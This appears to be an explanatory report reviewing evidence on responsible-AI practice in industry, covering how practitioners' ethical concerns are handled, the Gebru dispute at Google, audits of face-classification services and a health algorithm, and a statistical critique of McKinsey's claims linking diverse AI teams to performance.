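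*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. This doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect it, because interviews were the most common method (106 studies, with an average of 27 participants each), and practitioners who are asked about obstacles will report some.

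In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267 about what they needed to build fairer products. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) used interviews to find out which company structures help or hinder responsible AI. At that time, according to Deng and colleagues, fairness tests usually happened because one employee pushed for them or the public had complained.

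Since 2023, more practitioners have described regular testing procedures and specialised jobs. Some of this change could come from researchers interviewing different people. But when one researcher re-interviewed 26 practitioners in 2023, three years after first speaking to them, they also thought their field was taking AI ethics more seriously. Practitioners still complain about time, staffing and the priority their work gets.

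### A bug is easier to fix than a business model

Widder and colleagues found that concerns were harder to resolve the more they challenged what the company wanted. They also surveyed 115 people, recruited partly through online forums. The respondents volunteered because they had concerns, so the study shows what can happen when people raise them, but not how often it happens.

| What the concern was about | Example | What happened |
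|---|---|---|
| A bug | The fault in the crane software | The company investigated and resolved it |
| A feature | An app that would track workers' location all the time | The manager agreed about privacy but rejected a fix as too much work |
| A whole product | Telecoms equipment that an engineer suspected was for surveillance | He felt powerless because it was already in use |
| The company's business | Payday loans | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

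The location-tracking case shows that measuring only what teams notice can miss whether the product changes. The engineer saw the problem and had a solution, switching tracking off outside the work site. His manager agreed that it was a problem, but the fix was not made because it would take too long.

Some engineers succeeded by giving a reason other than their ethical concerns for the change. A machine-learning researcher worried that software for identifying strangers' faces would lead to surveillance and bias. He told his managers that the team was too small for the job, and they moved to the easier task of checking whether two photographs show the same person. Others quit or threatened to. One later heard that the client had cancelled the project, and another found that the company had hired someone else.

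### Who can delay a launch?

Suppose a tester discovers two weeks before launch that a model for ranking job applicants marks women down for career breaks. She probably can't delay the launch herself. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Interviewees said that product managers usually controlled a project's time and money, and that senior leaders set the launch dates. A former engineer added that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

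The tester therefore has to persuade the product manager, whose company probably judges him by revenue or the number of monthly users. Neither figure measures harm to rejected applicants. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that restricting harmful activity would cost less than allowing it, and he never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months, and reorganisations like these can break up the relationships that ethics staff rely on to persuade people.

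Even a sympathetic manager may be able to change little if the model is already trained. Interviewees had better experiences when teams consulted them early, while the design could still change. A few worked for companies that required an impact assessment at the start of each project and sent sensitive products to a committee for approval. Under rules like these, the tester wouldn't have to rely on persuasion.

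Only 25 people took part out of more than 150 whom the researchers contacted, and many of the others refused because of confidentiality agreements. The interviewees may have been unusually frustrated. But outside experts have similar trouble. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that nobody carried out. (That could be one recommendation out of many, so it doesn't mean that companies ignore 80% of their advice.)

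### Who takes the risk?

An engineer who objects may risk losing their job. The engineers in *It's about power* found it easier to object if they had savings or no children to support. Work visas made it harder, because a visa holder who loses a job may have to find another quickly or leave the country. Hiring engineers on work visas can make a team more diverse in nationality, but they may be the team members least free to object.

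Many developers would apparently agree to build something ethically doubtful. In a 2024 survey of 421 developers, described in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025), which probably draws on the same survey, also reports pressure from superiors. According to *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), people who keep objecting can wear themselves out, especially if nobody else on the team supports them.

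Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed thought this burden falls most heavily on marginalised staff. A Black woman who had worked at several technology companies said that people who have experienced discrimination are often the most committed to this work. She felt she had to speak up when something was going badly wrong, and to stay diplomatic when colleagues were harsh. But one White man left his job because he expected that he would one day have to blow the whistle without any protection. Twenty-five interviews can't show how much the risk differs between groups.

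The burden may be worst for a token member, whom colleagues treat as the representative of a whole group. If 18% of engineers were women, as among LinkedIn's new "members of technical staff", and engineers joined teams of five at random, about 41% of teams would have exactly one woman, or nearly two-thirds of the teams with any women. Colleagues may expect her to judge every feature on behalf of women, on top of her own work, and may dismiss her objections as personal. They may also wrongly conclude that a feature is harmless if she has nothing to say about it.

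The survey by Olson and colleagues seems to contradict this. Women were more likely than men to feel that their employer valued their opinions on ethical issues, and Black respondents were more likely than White ones to report that their views had influenced the product. However, the two largest groups were White men from richer countries (62 people) and Black women from poorer ones (61), so the survey can't separate the effects of gender, race and region. About a third of the respondents lived in Africa, where a Black engineer will usually not be in a racial minority at work, so their answers reveal little about the experience of the only Black engineer on a team in California.

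### Timnit Gebru and Google

The best-known dispute of this kind ended in December 2020, when the computer scientist Timnit Gebru left Google. She co-led its Ethical AI team and had co-written *Gender Shades*. She had also co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, including biased training data and energy use. Google's managers told her to withdraw that paper or remove the Google employees' names.

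Gebru said that Google fired her, but Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, told staff that she had resigned. By her account, she asked who had criticised the paper and why, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google wouldn't meet her conditions, but the company ended her employment at once, while she was on holiday. Dean wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for review one day before the deadline instead of two weeks, that it ignored too much relevant research, and that Google had accepted her decision to leave. Gebru had also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's diversity efforts, and a manager gave that email as a reason for ending her employment immediately.

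The case shows that even a senior and famous researcher can lose her position in a dispute over a warning about AI. It can't show how often this happens, or whether Google would have treated a White man the same way. The dispute was also about publishing research, not about a fault in a particular product. But many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned the case as evidence of the risk to marginalised staff, so it may have discouraged others from speaking up, whichever account is right.

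### What makes start-ups act on their principles?

Small companies have less money to spend on ethics and often have no ethics specialists. In *Ethical AI Development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) surveyed AI start-ups and found that 58% had a set of AI principles. Start-ups were more likely to have principles if they shared data with large technology firms, if privacy regulation had affected them, or if they had institutional investors beyond the first round of funding.

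Principles are easy to write, so dropping training data or turning down business is better evidence that a start-up takes them seriously. Start-ups that shared data with large technology firms and had experience with the EU's data protection law (GDPR) were more likely to do these things. This suggests that pressure from partners and regulators matters, but the result is observational, and these start-ups may also have been better managed or better funded. Impink added in a 2024 presentation, *AI Startups and Ethics*, that start-ups have few spare resources for such steps.

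In *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), a later version of the survey, start-ups with ethics policies were more likely to hire women and ethnic minorities as programmers and to look for diverse training data. A link between diverse hiring and diverse data doesn't show that the programmers asked for better data. It is just as possible that the same founders wrote the policy, hired the programmers and chose the data.

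Researchers can create a link between diversity and good practice by counting diverse hiring as good practice. Gilbert + Tobin's *Start-ups and AI ethics*, a law firm's summary of the survey, reports that almost 80% of the start-ups had taken at least one action in favour of ethics, and hiring a minority or female programmer counted as one. By that definition, companies with more diverse programmers will score higher on ethics even if they never test a model.

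### Does the model get better?

A company can write more documents and hold more reviews without improving its models. Deng and colleagues call it "symbolic compliance" when a company satisfies a regulator without changing what it does, and they suspect this is already happening in AI.

A model can improve a great deal after outside researchers raise a concern. When Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in the health-care algorithm, its manufacturer repeated their analysis on its own data and got the same result. The researchers and the manufacturer then developed a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone, which reduced the bias by 84% on one measure. That figure comes from a trial of the new version, so it doesn't show what happened to patients.

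The other case is the test of face-classification services in *Gender Shades*. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies it covered had released new versions. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Service | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
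| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |

Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first test, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This suggests that publicly naming the first three companies pushed them to fix the problem. But nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too. The second test also reused the first test's photographs, so the first three companies' services may have improved less on other pictures.

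In both cases, the outsiders measured a specific fault, and repeating the measurement showed whether a change had worked. The companies didn't need a more diverse team to repair the fault once somebody else had found it.

Tests inside companies often go wrong because people misunderstand the tools. In one study that Deng and colleagues describe, practitioners tried to make a model fair by deleting the column for sex, although a model can often infer sex from other data. In another, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit and then picked which ones to use to justify the model.

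Several studies found that practitioners couldn't distinguish between two common measures, disparate impact and equal opportunity. Disparate impact compares how often a model selects people from each group, while equal opportunity compares how often it selects the qualified people in each group. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are qualified for a job, and the model selects exactly those 80 people. It passes on equal opportunity because it selects every qualified person. But it selects women only 60% as often as men, below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb for disparate impact. A team that doesn't understand the difference could report either result and believe it had settled whether the model is fair.

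Only two of the 161 studies in the review used controlled experiments with practitioners. The review excluded studies that tested algorithms without involving practitioners, so more experiments exist on technical methods for reducing bias. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, a reminder about bias mainly reduced the scatter of errors, and most engineers didn't follow the technical guidance. Training and checklists may work better in other forms, but a company should measure the model's errors before and after introducing them.

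### Different people or different professions?

The evidence on raising concerns is more about individuals than teams, and it treats demographic and professional differences separately. The main sources on demographic differences are the survey by Olson and colleagues, whose groups overlap, and interviews such as those with developers on four AI teams in Brazil and Portugal. Neither compares the products of diverse and uniform teams.

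Studies of different professions describe more clearly how concerns pass from person to person. Deng and colleagues cite cases in which user researchers turned complaints about a language model into instructions that engineers could use. In health care, doctors working with AI companies objected that the rush to market conflicted with patient care. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries and found that managers, developers, testers and security specialists differed in how well they knew ethical principles and ways to reduce risk.

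But adding a profession also adds a chance of misunderstanding. Engineers often lack training in explaining fairness test results to managers and lawyers, while specialists in law or ethics struggle to turn a policy into instructions for engineers. Outside experts are expensive and busy, and some attempts to involve them failed because of scheduling conflicts. A lawyer who joins a week before release may have no more effect than the tester who discovered the problem late.

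None of these studies combined records of who was on each team, what the team did about the risks it noticed, and how the finished model's errors changed. A large company could collect all three. It could also randomly choose half of its projects and require their managers to answer every concern in writing before release. If the models from those projects improved more than the rest, the rule would be the likely cause. The company could then check whether the rule helped diverse teams more than uniform ones, though that comparison would be observational.

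## Do organisations with more diverse AI staff do better, and is diversity the reason?

In a 2022 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, organisations with more women and ethnic minorities among their AI developers were more likely to report large earnings from AI. McKinsey compared earnings, not the fairness or accuracy of the organisations' models. Bigger budgets, wider recruiting or earlier success could explain the link even if diversity had no effect. Studies of company executives and of research papers have similar problems.

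### McKinsey's 2022 survey

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022) surveyed 1,492 people online about their employers. Half of them (744) said their organisation used AI in at least one part of the business, and McKinsey asked only these people about AI staff. On average, they reported that 27% of the employees developing AI were women and 25% were from racial or ethnic minorities, while 29% said their organisation had no minority employees developing AI.

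In a McKinsey survey, organisations where women made up at least 25% of AI developers were 3.2 times as likely as others to be "AI high performers", and those where minorities made up at least 25% were more than twice as likely. McKinsey counted an organisation as a high performer if the respondent attributed at least 20% of its 2021 earnings before interest and taxes to AI. About 8% of respondents worked for one.

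This definition doesn't measure how profitable a company is. A company that earns $10 million, including $2 million from AI, is a high performer, but one that earns $10 billion, including $1.5 billion from AI, is not. The definition also doesn't measure how well the models work. A bank could qualify by earning a lot from a lending model that wrongly turns down applicants from one ethnic group.

Helen Mayhew, a McKinsey partner, says in the report that bias issues "will proliferate when organizations lack a diverse enough team" to call them out. She cites no study for this, and McKinsey's figures on diversity cover only earnings.

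High performers did report more responsible-AI practice, such as testing whether models are valid and monitoring them over time. But this doesn't show that organisations with diverse teams do more of it. If six of ten high performers have diverse teams and six monitor their models, as few as two may do both. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the survey, suggested in VentureBeat's *McKinsey state of AI 2022 highlights stubborn adoption plateau* (2022) that high performers' better risk management "might just have to do with maturity".

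### How solid is "3.2 times"?

McKinsey doesn't say how many organisations the ratio is based on. If 8% of the 744 respondents worked for high performers, there were about 60. But the report's charts on hiring and recruiting cover only 51 high performers and 413 others, so the number may be closer to 50.

If the same 464 people answered the question about women, and half of their organisations reached the 25% mark, a ratio of 3.2 would mean that about 39 of the 232 organisations above the mark were high performers, compared with about 12 of the 232 below it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.7 to 6. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the link, but the true ratio could be much lower or higher than 3.2. If five of the respondents from those 39 high performers had overestimated the share of women, and their organisations belonged below the mark, the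 ratio would drop to about 2.

The real margin of error is probably wider. McKinsey gave more weight to answers from countries with larger economies, so if a large economy had few respondents, those few could shift the result. McKinsey also doesn't explain why it chose 25% as the dividing line. That is a natural choice because it's close to the average share, but if McKinsey chose it after looking at the results, the link would look stronger than it is.

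A more serious problem is that the same person estimated both the diversity of the AI staff and the earnings from AI. The respondents had many kinds of jobs, and a marketing manager may know neither figure. If people simply guess, their errors will usually weaken a real link. But someone who admires their employer may overestimate both figures, while a disgruntled colleague may underestimate both, which can make the two appear linked when they aren't.

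### Did later surveys repeat the finding?

McKinsey published no new figure on the diversity of AI teams in *The state of AI in early 2024* (2024), in *The state of AI*, its report on a July 2024 survey, or in *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 possible predictors of high performance. Having a diverse team was not among the practices it ranked as most important, which included redesigning workflows and deciding when people should check a model's output. McKinsey may have asked about diversity in these years without publishing the answers.

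A new figure would also be hard to compare with the old one, because the definition of a high performer has changed. High performers must now attribute at least 5% of earnings to AI, instead of 20%, and also describe its value as "significant". They made up about 6% of respondents in both 2025 and 2026.

The later surveys give a reason to doubt the 2022 result. Every management practice that Singla and colleagues tested was positively correlated with the value organisations said they got from AI. All 12 practices for adopting generative AI in the July 2024 survey were also positively correlated with it. Every practice may help, but it may also be that well-run companies do most of these things, or that enthusiastic respondents say yes to most questions. In a survey where so many practices are linked to success, a link between diversity and success is weak evidence that diversity matters.

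### Other explanations for the link

Money is the most obvious confound. In 2022, high performers were nearly eight times as likely as others to spend at least 20% of their digital budgets on AI, and more than five times as likely to spend over 20% of their revenue on digital technology. A company with that much money for AI can buy better data and more computing power. It can also hire more recruiters and pay higher salaries, which help it attract women when few are available.

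High performers also recruited more widely. Of these organisations, 58% hired AI staff from leading technical universities, compared with 36% of other organisations, and 46% hired from leading technology companies, compared with 23%. They were also more likely to use training academies and programmes focused on diversity. A company that looks in more places will probably find both more women and better engineers. The better engineers could then improve its results even if mixing men and women made no difference.

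Success could also have come before diversity. People like to work for companies that are doing well, and high performers had less trouble filling some AI jobs. The earnings were for 2021, but respondents described their staff in May or August 2022. Staff usually change slowly, so a company with many women in 2022 probably had many in 2021 too, but the survey can't show whether the women or the earnings came first.

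Company size can also create a link between diversity and success. Suppose every company hires from a pool that is 20% women. A team of four needs at least one woman to reach the 25% mark, which happens 59% of the time. A team of 100 needs at least 25, which happens only 13% of the time. Small teams would therefore count as diverse far more often, even though every company hires in the same way. If small companies also get a larger share of their earnings from AI, as a start-up with a single AI product does, diverse teams will look more successful.

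It isn't clear whether small companies get more of their earnings from AI. In the early 2024 survey, most high performers in generative AI had revenue below $1 billion, but so do most companies in these surveys, so this doesn't show that small companies do better.

Industry also affects the comparison, though it may hide a benefit of diversity rather than exaggerate one. AI companies should find it easy to attribute a fifth of their earnings to AI, but in LinkedIn's data women hold a slightly smaller share of AI roles at those companies than at others. If the same was true in McKinsey's sample, comparing companies within one industry would strengthen the link between diversity and performance.

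Differences between countries could make the link between diversity and performance look stronger or weaker than it is. The 744 respondents included 260 in Europe, 190 in North America and 102 in Greater China. The share of women in AI and the meaning of "minority" vary between these places, and people may also differ in how readily they credit AI with results. In Greater China, 61% of respondents said their organisation used AI to support sustainability, compared with 30% in North America. Some of that gap may reflect how people answer surveys.

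McKinsey does not describe adjusting its diversity figures for any of these factors. Ethics policies are another possible confound, since AI start-ups that had them were more likely to hire women and minorities as programmers.

### How a confound can produce the whole ratio

Suppose that 25% of rich companies and 2% of poor ones are high performers, and that diversity has no effect on either group. Suppose also that half of the companies with diverse AI teams are rich, compared with a tenth of the others. The table applies these invented numbers to 1,000 companies with diverse AI teams and 1,000 without.

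| | Companies with diverse AI teams | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rich companies | 500 | 100 |
| High performers among them | 125 (25%) | 25 (25%) |
| Poor companies | 500 | 900 |
| High performers among them | 10 (2%) | 18 (2%) |
| All high performers | 135 (13.5%) | 43 (4.3%) |

Companies with diverse teams are 3.1 times as likely as other companies to be high performers, almost exactly McKinsey's ratio. But a low-performing company that hired more women would still have a 2% chance of becoming a high performer.

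The false link disappears if a researcher compares rich companies only with rich ones and poor companies only with poor ones, but this requires a good measure of wealth. Suppose the measure puts a fifth of all companies in the wrong category. Among the companies labelled rich, about 20% of those with diverse teams and 9% of the others would be high performers, a ratio of 2.2. Among those labelled poor, the ratio would be 2.5. The researcher could truthfully report a strong link after adjusting for wealth, even though diversity did not cause it.

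The 2025 survey gives some idea of how realistic the example is. Among respondents who knew their organisation's budget, 35% of 100 high performers and 7% of 1,098 others said it spent more than a fifth of its digital budget on AI. So roughly 31% of the heavy spenders were high performers, compared with 6% of the rest. Using these rates instead of the invented 25% and 2% would make the ratio in the example 2.2.

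Spending could therefore explain much of McKinsey's ratio, but probably not all of it. To explain that much, spending would have to be strongly linked to diversity, and McKinsey doesn't report whether it is. Several weaker confounds could explain the rest, as could a real benefit of diversity.

A better study would follow the same companies for several years, using payroll records and accounts instead of one person's estimates. It could then check whether earnings from AI rose after the share of women rose. Comparing each company with itself would remove the effect of differences that stay constant, such as country and usually industry. It wouldn't rule out the possibility that a new chief executive had changed both the hiring policy and the AI strategy.

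### Executives and company profits

McKinsey wrote that its result for AI teams was consistent with its earlier studies of diversity. In four reports between 2015 and 2023, it compared the race and ethnicity of executives at large companies with the companies' profits. In the most recent report, companies in the top quarter for senior ethnic representation were 39% more likely to outperform than those in the bottom quarter, according to Personnel Today.

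In *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*, accounting professors Green and Hand (2024) tried to reproduce this kind of result. McKinsey wouldn't give them its data or the names of the companies it had studied, so they used the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. Like McKinsey's researchers, they judged race or ethnicity from names and photographs, and they did this for 6,931 executives. They also used McKinsey's diversity score, which is Blau's index divided by its highest possible value.

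The table shows the share of companies whose profit margin was above the median for their industry.

| Study | Most diverse quarter | Least diverse quarter |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's 2015 report, 186 companies in the US and Canada | 61% | 41% |
| Green and Hand, S&P 500 companies | 54.0% | 51.2% |

The gap that Green and Hand found could easily be due to chance (p = 0.65). They also looked at other measures, such as sales growth and return to shareholders, and ran 40 statistical tests in all. Of these, 37 showed no significant link, one showed a positive link and two showed negative ones.

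The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because a true gap of 5 or 10 points would fit both results. Green and Hand estimate that McKinsey had only about 47 companies in each quartile, so the 95% confidence interval for its 20-point gap runs from roughly 0 to 40 points. The interval for their own 2.8-point gap runs from about −10 to 15 points. But Green and Hand also found a correlation of just 0.02 between diversity score and profit margin across all S&P 500 companies. With about 500 companies, that makes a true correlation much above 0.1 unlikely. The average correlation in studies of individual teams is also close to zero.

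The studies may also differ because McKinsey included international companies, or because the two teams classified executives differently. Green mentioned both possibilities but said he couldn't settle the question without McKinsey's data, according to Legal Insurrection's *Study Challenges Claim That Business Benefits From "Diversity"* (2024), a post on a conservative blog.

Another objection is that McKinsey's 2015 report compared the diversity of executives in 2014 with profits from 2010 to 2013. Executives can't affect profits from before they were hired, but a profitable company may have more time and money to recruit diverse executives. Hand and Green (2021) argue in *Does Diversity Deliver Better Firm Financial Performance* that McKinsey acknowledged this problem in its reports but seemed to ignore it in public. They cite Vivian Hunt, a co-author of the reports, who said leading companies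 were pursuing diversity because it was "driving real business results".

In a statement for Chicago Booth's *Do Diverse Leadership Teams Produce Better Performance*, McKinsey replied that it stands by its findings and has always presented them as correlation, not causation. It also tried to fix the timing problem in its latest study by measuring diversity at the start of the period, and still found a correlation with profits, according to the column *Diversity was supposed to make us rich. Not so much* (2024). That makes it less likely that the profits came first, but good management may explain both the diverse executives and the later profits. Outsiders also can't check the result while the companies' names remain secret.

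Green and Hand copied McKinsey's original timing, so their failure to find a link doesn't show whether diversity raises later profits either. Bermiss, Green and Hand (2023) tested that separately in *Does Greater Diversity in Executive Race/Ethnicity Reliably Predict Better Future Firm Financial Performance?* They recorded who the executives of S&P 500 companies were, then looked at the companies' results in the following financial year.

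A Chicago Booth article describes 270 tests, covering nine measures of racial and ethnic diversity, six measures of performance and five years. Just under 5% were statistically significant, which is about what chance alone would produce, though the article elsewhere gives the number as nine, or about 3%. Results for the share of women were similar. However, one year may be too short for a new executive to affect profits, so these tests could have missed a slower benefit.

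Bermiss also told Jason Collins, writing for Academy of Management Today, that diversity at the top of these companies didn't noticeably hurt performance. He warns that companies that justify diverse hiring by its effect on profits may lose support for it if profits don't rise.

This is indirect evidence about AI, because most of these executives don't build models. But it weakens McKinsey's argument that the AI result fits an established pattern, because other researchers haven't been able to reproduce that pattern.

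### Women, men and citations

Research papers list their authors, so they can be used to study actual teams. In *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?*, Zhang, Zeng and Zhao (2026) examined 14,004 papers with two or more authors, dating from 1979 to 2021, from the three leading conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They identified authors' gender mainly from names and counted the citations each paper received within two years.

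Women made up 22% of the authors. Men alone wrote 45% of the papers, mixed teams wrote 53% and women alone wrote just under 3%. The researchers measured each team's gender mix with Blau's index and fitted a curve to the citations. Citations rose as teams became more mixed, peaked at an index of 0.184 (about 10% of one gender and 90% of the other), and then fell. Zhang and colleagues found a similar peak, at 11%, for papers in library and information science, and recommend a share of 5% to 15%.

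Only teams of seven or more authors can follow that advice, because one woman in a team of six is already 17% of the team, which is above the 15% limit. Most of the papers with several authors had only two, three or four.

The table shows the fitted curve's estimates for a team with one woman, compared with an all-male team. Since the index treats the genders alike, the figures also apply to one man in a team of women.

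| Authors | Share of women, if there is one | Blau's index | Difference in citations on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | −14% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.44 | −7% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.38 | −1% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.32 | +4% |
| 7 | 14% | 0.24 | +7% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.18 | +8% |

Larger teams get more citations, which is a simpler explanation for the curve than one woman being bad for a small team and good for a large one. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for team size only by separating papers with fewer than six authors from papers with six or more. Papers in the larger group got about 25% more citations, but the adjustment doesn't account for differences within each group, such as between two authors and five, or seven and 20.

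This rough adjustment could produce the whole curve, even if gender had no effect. If authors teamed up at random, about 65% of two-person teams would have an index of 0, because both authors would be the same gender, and the rest would have the maximum of 0.5. Small teams would therefore be common at both ends of the curve. An index between 0 and 0.27 is possible only with seven or more authors. If papers with more authors get more citations, citations will be highest somewhere in the middle.

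The researchers could test this by comparing only papers with the same number of authors. When they repeated the analysis with another measure of diversity, the peak moved to a share of about 7%, equivalent to one woman in a team of 14 or 15. They got a similar result using citations over five years, but a longer period doesn't solve the problem of team size.

Zhang and colleagues didn't adjust for the authors' experience or earlier publications either. A well-known professor with a large laboratory may attract both more women and more citations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a cause, but they still offer their range as a guide to building teams. Citations are also a poor measure of model quality, because researchers can cite a paper hundreds of times for its convenient dataset even if models trained on that dataset make more errors for women.

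In a much larger study, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, Yang and colleagues compared mixed teams with single-gender teams of the same size across more than 6.6 million medical research papers. Mixed teams wrote more novel and more highly cited papers, and their advantage was greatest when women and men were equally represented. This study is also observational, and medicine may differ from AI. But it accounted for team size better and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the best mix, so an AI laboratory has no good reason to aim for one woman in ten.
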